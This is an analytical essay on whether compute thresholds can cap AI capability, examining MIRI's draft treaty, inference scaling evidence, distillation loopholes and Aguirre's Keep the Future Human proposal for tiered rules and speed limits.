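Lowering the limit works only for a while. With a threefold yearly gain, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years to hold ability constant. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in 27 days at full speed, without any monitoring. With a tenfold gain, the limit would have to fall to 10^21 FLOP, and the same chips would need less than a day. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that if algorithmic progress continued, limits on compute would eventually become unworkable,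 for example if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The draft therefore also restricts research. The restrictions cover new training methods that would "significantly increase" AI ability towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to reach it, better AI chips, and ways of spreading training over many sites. The technical body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to ban. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as much as steady progress, since the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, or roughly two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate. They also fear that a completely different approach to AI might need far less compute.

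The draft's compute limit is precise, but it depends on the vague word "significantly". Anyone can check whether a run used more than 10^24 FLOP, but people will disagree about whether a new way of filtering data "significantly" increases ability. The limit will keep restricting ability as intended only if the technical body makes thousands of such decisions well.

The research restrictions also assume that people do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. Barnett points out that tracking them would help much less if AI systems could do the work themselves. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not obviously do so. There are signs that this is changing. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days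 in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

### Models that already exist

The draft lets people keep using every model built before it takes effect. Scher and colleagues explain that developers have openly released many of these models and nobody could stop people from running them. As a result, the real ceiling when the treaty begins is the best existing model, not 10^24 FLOP. A treaty that began in late 2025 would have left the models of that time in use, while one that began today would also allow GPT-6 Astra and the internal OpenAI model that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

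Delay therefore raises the capability ceiling even if nobody changes the compute limit. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Astra scores 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a year's delay would allow a rise more than three times the gap between those two models.

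Developers could also improve the old models. The draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which is 1% of the compute used in a 10^25 FLOP training run. Post-training typically used about that share when Heim and Koessler found that it could significantly improve a model. MIRI intended the limit to prevent large modifications. It may prevent the most compute-intensive reinforcement learning, but developers could still make worthwhile upgrades using approved methods.

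Developers can also transfer an existing model's abilities to a new one through distillation. They train a "student" model on answers from a strong "teacher", which takes much less compute than training the teacher did. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a run of 10^24 FLOP could reproduce most of the ability of a teacher trained with 3.3 × 10^25. The ratio could be quite different for today's models, which are far larger than DistilBERT. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, though, *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that distillation usually gives better results than reinforcement learning and takes much less compute.

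For distillation, the draft counts only the compute used to train the student model. Inspectors could refuse a distillation run above 10^22 FLOP because they would see the data, but smaller runs need no permission. Ordinary distillation probably spreads existing ability more than it raises the highest level. But it means that a small training run won't necessarily produce a weak model, and a small student needs little compute per copy, so many copies can be run.

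The other gap is in the definition of training, which covers only computation that changes a model's parameters. It excludes the computation used to produce the teacher model's answers. It also excludes letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which can make the model considerably more capable. Scher and colleagues knew of this weakness, and they mention OpenAI's first reasoning models as an early sign that progress might depend less on large training runs. They also exclude prompting from the methods their treaty regulates.

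### A ban or a first filter

Researchers were arguing about compute thresholds before MIRI wrote its draft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's 2024 argument that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler replied later in 2024 that this criticism lacked nuance about what the thresholds were for. The laws they examined mostly used compute to pick out models for reporting and testing, and based decisions about safeguards on the results. They accepted that regulators might also impose precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators could lift them if the model turned out to be safe. They added that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but that a regulator who learns that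 the models above it pose little risk should raise it.

This defence gives little support to MIRI's ban, because under the draft, whether a model may exist depends on compute alone. A developer also can't show that a banned model would have been safe, because nobody is allowed to train it. The ban has to rest on the argument about timing, that compute is the only usable measure available before a dangerous system exists. That argument is sound within its limits, but it makes Hooker's objection more serious, because the whole decision would depend on that one measure.

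Later work has focused more on what happens after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists extra computation at run time and distillation among the ways to get around a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute thresholds are still a useful first screen but can't govern a model once it is trained. Barnett defends limits on training for almost the same reason. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so controlling its use would mean monitoring far more places, and it is much easier never to train it. This is a good reason to limit training, but it doesn't make FLOP a better measure of ability.

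### Capping all research compute

A 2026 proposal would cap all of a company's research computation, with a limit on single runs only as a backstop. It would also place a progressive tax on research compute below the cap. The proposal is meant to slow the discovery of better algorithms, which takes many experiments.

Under MIRI's rule, a company with enough chips for 10^26 FLOP of research in a year could ask to do a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP and learn something from each. Under a total cap of 10^25 FLOP, it could do only ten, and every failed experiment would use up part of the allowance. If the cap included run-time computation, it would also count the computation used by teacher models to produce answers for distillation and by AI systems to do research. A total cap therefore addresses the drift directly, while a limit on single runs leaves it to separate rules about research.

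But a total cap slows progress without stopping it at any particular level. A company that used its full allowance every year would keep improving its models, and if efficiency still rose threefold a year, the same allowance would provide 27 times as much effective compute after three years. This is consistent with the proposal's aim, which is to move slowly through dangerous levels of ability and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. Using the cap to hold AI at human level would require some other measure to show when AI had reached that level.

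The cap also requires distinguishing research from ordinary business. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to find out what an existing one is being used for. The same model on the same chips can answer customers' questions and design training experiments, but only the experiment design would count towards the cap.

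## From o1 to gpt-oss: extra computation at run time

A limit on training compute is based on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do. That became less true in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning" model. Earlier language models usually began answering immediately, whereas o1 first writes a long chain of thought in which it breaks the problem into steps, corrects mistakes and tries other approaches. Each token requires another pass through the model, so a longer chain of thought uses more inference compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference compute to giving the employee more time on the job.

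OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the extra time productive. In a chart published with o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised scores on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised them from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying on these figures because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes and the chart has few data points.

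The MIRI draft doesn't count this extra computation because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and including it would add very little to the FLOP total anyway. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, processing a token takes about a third as much computation at run time as in training, or roughly 2N FLOP for a model that uses N parameters per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, so generating fifty million tokens would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, ignoring the extra computation needed for long texts. That is one two-millionth of the draft's 10^24 limit.

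### A capped model that works for longer

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, described two ways in which inference could undermine limits on training. The first is that people can raise the ability of a finished model by spending more compute on each answer. Ord gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

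By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP. That is close to 10^27 FLOP, the threshold at which the loosest treaty proposal would start to ban training.

The user pays for the extra compute at every use. OpenAI's o3, at its highest setting, cost about $3,000 for each ARC-AGI puzzle, according to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a person would solve one for less than $5. A system like this might reach human level at a price hardly anyone would pay, which Ord sees as a chance to study it before it spreads. That chance may not last long, because Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

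High prices also matter less to someone who needs only a few answers, because they can spend 100,000 times the normal amount on a few important tasks and the normal amount on everything else. A handful of tasks may be the only ones that matter for a ceiling meant to prevent catastrophe.

The main obstacle Ord named is that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more compute doesn't help, and raising the plateau takes research. Ord first wrote that inference scaling threatened to break compute thresholds. The revised version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), says only that it complicates them, because heavily trained models benefit from inference too and will probably remain the most capable. That supports using thresholds as a first filter, but a ceiling also has to keep models below the threshold from becoming too capable.

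### The exchange rate between training and inference

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how much extra inference compute it would take to replace training compute. Their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI quotes, was that each technique saves about a factor of 10 in training for somewhat more than a factor of 10 in inference, but the estimates varied widely between techniques. Tree search, which game-playing programs use to look ahead, traded the two one for one, up to a factor of about 40. When answers were hard to check, repeated attempts at a problem needed about 28 times the inference to save a factor of 10 in training, and could save no more than that. When answers were easy to check, the saving could reach a factor of 1,000, but at a million times the inference.

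In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written as part of a fellowship with MIRI's governance team, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the exchange rate in newer models. The data were Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and the test scores and token counts published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs models on standard tests. For each of four tests, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band, then repeated this for models with similar training compute. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

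One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which someone with a PhD scores roughly 70%. To reach 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the test, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, a difference of 1.16 orders of magnitude rather than the 1.4 that Ruiloba Portilla reports. The correct figure still fits Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate, but it means that replacing training with inference takes less extra computation than the post reports.

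| Estimate | Inference that replaces a tenfold increase in training | Inference that lifts a 10^24 model to the level of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tree search | 10× | Out of range |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 14× | About 3,000× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25× | About 16,000× |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27× | About 19,000× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, repeated attempts with costly checking | 28× | Out of range |
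| Villalobos and Atkinson, repeated attempts with cheap checking | 100× | 1,000,000× |

The last column assumes the gains continue that far, but Epoch AI notes that the trade usually works only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, because larger models use more FLOP per token. Under the standard training recipe, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters. If the models in the GPQA comparison followed that recipe, the less-trained ones used only about 4.5 times as much inference compute, not 14 times. Many of them probably didn't follow it, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

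Where inference compute can substitute for training compute, a limit on training raises the total compute needed for a given level of ability but doesn't cap ability. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute on training and 10 on inference, and a tenfold cut in training can be offset by a tenfold increase in inference. If a new rule cuts training to 1 unit, the developer can get the same performance by using 100 units on inference. The total rises from 20 units to 101, which a rich company might well be willing to pay for.

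### gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b

Comparing models from different years and companies mixes the effect of training compute with many other differences. Ruiloba Portilla therefore also compared two models that OpenAI released together. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and gpt-oss-120b with about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about nine times as much. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP falls between them, so it would have allowed the smaller model and banned the larger one.

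Users can set how much effort both models put into reasoning. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla took each model's scores at low and high effort and calculated

β = (score at high effort − score at low effort) / (log₁₀ tokens at high effort − log₁₀ tokens at low effort)

β is the number of points a model gains each time its tokens increase tenfold. The larger model scored higher than the smaller one at any given number of tokens, but the ratio between their β values varied greatly. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more.

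The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder tests, though it didn't follow the order of difficulty exactly. On easier tests the smaller model could do well with some extra effort, and the larger one may have had less room to improve. This is moderately good news for a limit at 10^24 FLOP, because the smaller model, which the limit would permit, fell further behind on hard problems as both worked for longer. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, but the opposite seems to be true. If the larger model gets more out of each additional token on such tasks, extra tokens are a poor substitute for the training the smaller model lacks.

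The comparison covers only one pair of models, with two points for each model on each test. Two points can't show whether a model's gains are slowing down.

### Whether the gains run out

Ruiloba Portilla argues for keeping training thresholds mainly because using more tokens brings diminishing returns. In every half-year period, the average of the best scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened or fell. Over time, scores at a given number of tokens improved, and on most tests the top score came at a higher number of tokens, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend.

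This is weaker evidence for a plateau than it looks. The curves compare different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens, so they don't show how one model's performance changes as it uses more. The budgets were also small. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens is at most about 8,000 per question. Ruiloba Portilla adds that the analysis leaves out repeated attempts with filtering.

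The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested much larger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Each model could submit up to 999 answers. When its working grew too long for its input, the scaffolding replaced the earlier parts with a summary. The researchers counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the top of the tested token range.

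| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens per attempt) | Largest budget tested | Average gain over usual budget (points) | Models still improving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
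| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Short cyber tasks | Not given | 50 million | Not given | All ten |
| The Last Ones, a long cyber task | Not given | 100 million | Not given | Three of five |

Where performance plateaus depends heavily on the kind of work. On medical questions, more tokens made almost no difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that on short cyber tasks, no model had stopped improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only between 10 million and 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Returns were diminishing, because each equal gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last, but performance had not plateaued. The attempts were also affordable, costing about $10 on average and never more than $60.

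The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond that budget. Longer tasks generally need more tokens. In software and cyber work, AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work.

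These results don't show that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could do the same by working for longer. AISI tested leading models, which were probably trained with far more compute. On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models also levelled off early. In the cyber tests, the scaffolding gave the models feedback when they had succeeded, which is often missing in real work. On Humanity's Last Exam, this kind of feedback almost doubled the gain from extra tokens, from 8.3 points to 15.5.

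But AISI's work is evidence against treating the plateau as a fixed upper bound. Newer models solve harder tasks at high budgets, and solve them more reliably, so the point where extra compute stops helping keeps moving. Epoch AI notes that models can't solve some tasks with any amount of inference until a developer does more reinforcement learning. When o1 and o3 appeared, reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total cost of training. MIRI's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP might therefore let developers teach a small model to reason well.

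### Turning extra computation into a better model

Ord's second argument concerns inference during training. A developer can use a model's slow, expensive answers to train a new model of similar size that gives answers of the same quality quickly. This process is called iterated distillation and amplification.

1. Start with a model, M₀, that answers quickly.
2. Amplify it by giving it far more inference compute per problem, through long reasoning or search.
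3. Distil the results by training a new model, M₁, to produce the amplified answers directly.
4. Amplify M₁, whose answers should now be better than the amplified answers of M₀, and train M₂ on those. Continue until the new model can no longer learn anything useful from the amplified one.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned in this way. M₀ was a network with random parameters that estimated which moves were good and who was likely to win. For amplification, the program called the network thousands of times to search through possible moves and replies. It played 25,000 games against itself using this search, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winners. Ord calculates that the program completed about 1,160 such rounds, or 29 million games, in 40 days. After 36 hours, it was already better than the version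 that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, while the best human players had ratings in the low 3,000s. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. On the usual rating formula, that gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search. A test of the network alone would therefore have placed it under a human-level limit for Go, even though the same parameters far exceeded human level when the network could search.

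For a language model, M₀ could be a model that answers at once, and amplification could be the kind of reasoning that o1 does. It is uncertain how far the process would get. Ord says it might level off after a few rounds, need a larger model each time, or work only in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In October 2025, Ord saw the lack of any known success with language models as a reason for doubt, although OpenAI had reportedly used o1's output to train o3.

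Ruiloba Portilla found indirect evidence that the conditions for this cycle are improving. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data than would be best for a given training budget, which makes sense if they expect to run the models a great deal. Relative to the best size for their training compute, models shrank by about 42% a year. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given score fell by a median of 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the same data gave figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Cheap inference makes large amounts of good training data affordable, but it doesn't show that anyone has made the cycle work.

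### What a compute limit would need

One response is to lower the training limit to leave a margin for inference. Suppose L is the training compute a regulator considers safe without extra inference, K is the largest increase in inference that still helps, and a is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one of training. The limit should then be L / K^(1/a). If L is 10^24 and a is 1.4, the limit has to be about 4 × 10^22 when a hundredfold increase is the most that helps, and about 1.4 × 10^21 when a 10,000-fold increase still helps. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could perform that second amount of computation in a day.

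MIRI's own limit may need a smaller margin than this, because the 2025 models that guided the choice of 10^24 already included reasoning models such as R1. It would still need to allow for later improvements in the use of inference and for growth in the supply of inference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

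Another response is to limit the inference compute spent on each task. Ord objects that a threshold that includes inference would depend on how people use a model, which is harder to govern than the dangerous models that training thresholds regulate. A regulator would have to define a single task, and a user could split a long job into short ones and pass notes between them. A fixed limit would also allow more capability as models became more efficient. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach that score in December. A token limit would have had to fall almost ninefold in those eight months to hold performance at that level.

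Ord also suggests a second, lower training threshold for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy use of inference, for example 10^24 FLOP alongside a general threshold of 10^26. The rule would still apply to the model itself. But because nearly all leading models are now reasoning models, the lower threshold would soon be the only one that mattered.

The natural remedy for the second argument is to count the compute used to generate training data. Ord notes that the EU AI Act already counts inference during training towards its threshold, while MIRI's draft does not. The difference can be very large. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on it. Suppose a model generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning and failed attempts for every token that the developer keeps. Generating the data then takes about 333 times as much compute as training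 on it. A training run of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, small enough to need no report under MIRI's draft, would use data that took 10^24 FLOP to generate.

Counting that computation would slow iterated distillation and amplification more than ordinary training, because amplification uses so much inference. The rule would need to address text that a model first wrote for another purpose. A company that answers millions of customers' questions a day could later choose the best answers as training data, and its records would show most of the compute behind them as ordinary business.

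## Keep the Future Human: limiting kinds of AI and running speed

In *Close the Gates* (2024), Anthony Aguirre proposed a limit on training compute that would include the computation used to prepare a model's training data. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Its fourth version, *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), combines this limit with one on running speed and a definition of the kinds of AI that need the strictest control.

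Aguirre aims to keep AI's general capability at roughly human level, but he avoids using "human level" as a legal standard. One reason is that AI abilities are uneven. He also points out that people differ so much in any kind of mental work that there is no single human level.

*How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, divides the problem in two. Aguirre says governments should prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, and he uses numerical limits on compute because a prohibition needs definitions that are as crisp as possible. He says governments should manage powerful general systems below that level, where he accepts some grey areas and sorts systems by three properties.

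### Three properties and five tiers

| Property | A system is strong in it if | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or people can easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | It has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero (a game-playing program) | AlphaFold (which predicts protein structures), self-driving cars |
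| Intelligence | It matches human experts on its best tasks or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and an expert adviser that takes no action leaves the decision to a person. The proposed rules get stricter as a system gains more of these properties, and several rules require a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

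| Tier | System | Requirements for training | Requirements for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use, possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, plus features such as a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
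| RT-4 | Also above either compute limit | Banned | Banned |

Combining all three properties would therefore be legal, but only under conditions that developers probably can't meet yet. Aguirre would also make developers of such systems liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove fault, and executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that its compute is at most a tenth of the limits.

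GPT-4 falls in RT-1 because it is strong only in generality. GPT-6 Astra would probably fall in RT-3, because it works through long coding jobs, covers many fields and matches experts in several of them. Aguirre wanted to steer developers away from systems that combine these three strengths, but companies now sell them.

The three properties mainly describe the danger of losing control of a system rather than the danger of someone misusing it. Aguirre therefore makes an exception for an expert virology system, which he says should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. A regulator using the tiers would still need a list of dangerous subjects.

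### The two limits

Aguirre's fourth version limits the total computation behind any output to 10^27 FLOP and a system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. Regulators could adjust both limits. Companies would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips can reach the reporting speed, so reaching the speed limit would take about 100,000. Speed limits are unusual. The three sets of government thresholds that *Beyond Training* surveys all apply to training and place no obligation on inference.

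The third version, from September 2024, had lower limits of 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP per second for running speed. The training limit rose tenfold between the two versions, and the speed limit rose 10,000-fold.

In the third version, Aguirre justified the speed limit by arguing that people can't stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs dramatically faster than they do. He estimated that GPT-4 needed 560 trillion FLOP per token, and assumed that about seven tokens a second would keep up with human thought. GPT-4 would then need about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second to match human speed, and a limit of 10^16 would hold it to about two and a half times that speed.

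The figure of 560 trillion FLOP is almost certainly a thousand times too high. At two FLOP per active parameter, it implies 280 trillion active parameters, but Aguirre writes that models have up to trillions. If the correct figure is 560 billion FLOP, GPT-4 could match human speed with about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and the old limit would have allowed about 2,500 copies running at that speed.

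Reasoning models may explain why the limit rose to 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each ARC-AGI puzzle, and that a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would need about 10^20 FLOP per second, the same as the new limit, though Aguirre doesn't give this as the reason for it. The estimate of o3's computation may be too high, because a model with 100 billion active parameters would have to generate about five billion tokens per puzzle to reach even the low end.

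The same limit could therefore allow either one copy of a system that reasons heavily, running at human speed, or many millions of copies of a model that answers directly.

### Counting everything behind an output

Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* bases both limits on a "compute causal graph". For any output of an AI system, the graph contains every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. Three quantities follow from it:

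- Training Compute is all the computation behind a neural network, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- Output Compute is all the computation behind a particular output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, spends 10^25 FLOP generating its answers, and trains a student on them with 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft would count the student as a run of 10^24 FLOP, while Aguirre's rule would add all three amounts, giving it a Training Compute of 5.11 × 10^26 FLOP, about half the limit. The total for a second student trained on the first one's answers would include all of that compute. Successive rounds of fine-tuning also add up, so a developer couldn't stay under the limit by splitting a large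 run into small ones.

Output Compute keeps growing while an agent builds on its own earlier results, because each new output depends on all the previous ones. At the maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP per second, the agent would reach the limit on total compute, 10^27 FLOP, in 10^7 seconds (about 116 days), even if its training had used no compute. On this reading, the limit also restricts how long a fast system can work without people, because Aguirre stops the count wherever a person has made a "significant change" to the input.

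The accounting is much less precise at that point. A company could have an employee edit the agent's notes every week and argue that the count should start again. The treatment of failed experiments has a similar weakness. Models discarded on the basis of human judgment don't count, so a developer who trained a hundred models and let an employee choose the best would report about a hundredth of the computation. A cap on all research compute would include all of those runs.

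AI-written text on the web is another problem. Aguirre tells developers to assume that an earlier computation influenced an output unless they have a clear reason to think otherwise. A small model trained on a recent copy of the web will have some text by GPT-4 in its training data, and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Applied strictly, the rule would count that compute toward the small model's total and put it above the reporting threshold before its own training began. A regulator would need to exempt incidental AI text and decide how much text counts as incidental.

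Aguirre would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and work towards cryptographic proof of the FLOP that went into each output. He notes that the guidelines for counting computation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, are less precise than his and leave more of it out.

### Speed, copies and breadth

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a system to exceed human intelligence, which the online reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at jobs that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do mental work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

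Bostrom thought that each kind could eventually lead to the other two, so they differ only in what they can do directly. The distinction matters for a ceiling because most capability tests give problems to one copy of a model and mark the answers, which mainly measures quality. A system could look human-level on such a test and still be superhuman through its speed or the number of copies running.

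Amodei first gave the estimate of millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He based the speed on the models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds.

"Human speed" is ambiguous. An AI that writes a 500-word page (about 670 tokens) in 20 seconds produces about 33 tokens a second. That is far faster than a person writes, but only about five times the seven tokens a second that Aguirre uses for human thought. A legal speed limit would have to specify whether it compares AI with human reading, writing or thinking.

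In January 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. That would equal the work of 500 million such people at ordinary speed, though he wasn't forecasting the number of AI copies. Amodei also expects the physical world to slow AI systems down, since cells grow and experiments run at their own pace.

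Longer reasoning reduces these numbers. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Amodei's 50 million would become 500,000. Alternatively, the chips could run the original number of copies at a hundredth of the speed, which might make the AIs slower than people. Both options produce the same amount of work each day.

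Breadth is a further advantage, even for a single copy running at ordinary speed. Aguirre observes that no person performs at top-expert level on essentially all mental tasks, and that a system that did would resemble a large group of experts combined. Experts in a group have to spend time explaining their work to each other, and a team of ten specialists from different fields has 45 pairs of people who may need to do so. A single system that knows all ten fields avoids these explanations, so it could outperform the team without being better than any member in that person's own field.

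### What 10^20 FLOP per second allows

At two FLOP per parameter, a model with 10^11 active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 10^20 FLOP per second yields 5 × 10^8 tokens a second. That is enough for 50 million streams of text at ten tokens a second each, a rate slightly above Aguirre's figure for human thought. In practice the number of streams would be lower, because chips rarely reach full speed when generating text and long inputs take extra computation. But each stream can run without rest for 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee works.

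What the limit means depends on the thing it applies to.

| Unit | What 10^20 FLOP per second allows |
|---|---|
| One copy | No practical limit, since a copy at ten tokens a second uses only 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second |
| One model, wherever it runs | 50 million streams in total |
| One data centre | 50 million streams in each, so a company with ten centres could run 500 million |
| One group of copies that use each other's work | 50 million streams in each group, with no limit on the number of groups |

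Keep the Future Human doesn't use one of these consistently. In different places it applies the limit to a model's outputs, to a model, and to a system of connected networks and other software, while its hardware rules apply to clusters of chips. The causal definition points to the last row of the table. If a million customers ask a chatbot unrelated questions, the answer to one doesn't depend on the computation done for another, so each conversation has its own rate. If a million agents read and use each other's results, the final output depends on all their computation, so all of it counts toward one rate.

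That would be a sensible unit, because a coordinated group is more dangerous than the same number of unrelated conversations. However, the accounting rules also allow a shortcut that treats the speed of the whole cluster as the rate of a network running on it. For a busy chatbot, the shortcut would add up conversations that the definition counts separately, so the two methods could give results that differ by a factor of millions.

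Neither method holds a single copy to human speed, which was the original reason for the limit. A footnote in the third version of the essay has a better idea for this purpose. Regulators could require a minimum time between successive computations in any system that uses enough computation, which would slow each chain of thought no matter how many chips the developer had. The footnote also suggests starting with a simpler rule that limits how many chips can communicate at high bandwidth. That rule would do less to stop large groups of agents, because they can cooperate by exchanging text, which needs little bandwidth. Ord notes that developers can spread inference across different sites much more easily than training.

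Like a training limit, a fixed limit on FLOP rate would become looser as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the computation needed to run a model of a given ability fell that fast, the limit would allow almost 100 times as many copies after five years.

### Measuring the three properties separately

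The properties are easy to tell apart in narrow systems. AlphaFold is expert at one task and takes no action, while a self-driving car acts on its own but has a single job. They are harder to tell apart in language models. In the third version of his essay, Aguirre lists abilities in which AI still trailed people, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and warns that strengthening one often strengthens others.

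Autonomy, for example, depends heavily on reliability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90%. The second model could count as autonomous when the first did not, even though they differ only in accuracy. A regulator could measure autonomy by the length of task a model can finish, but that measure would also rise with intelligence.

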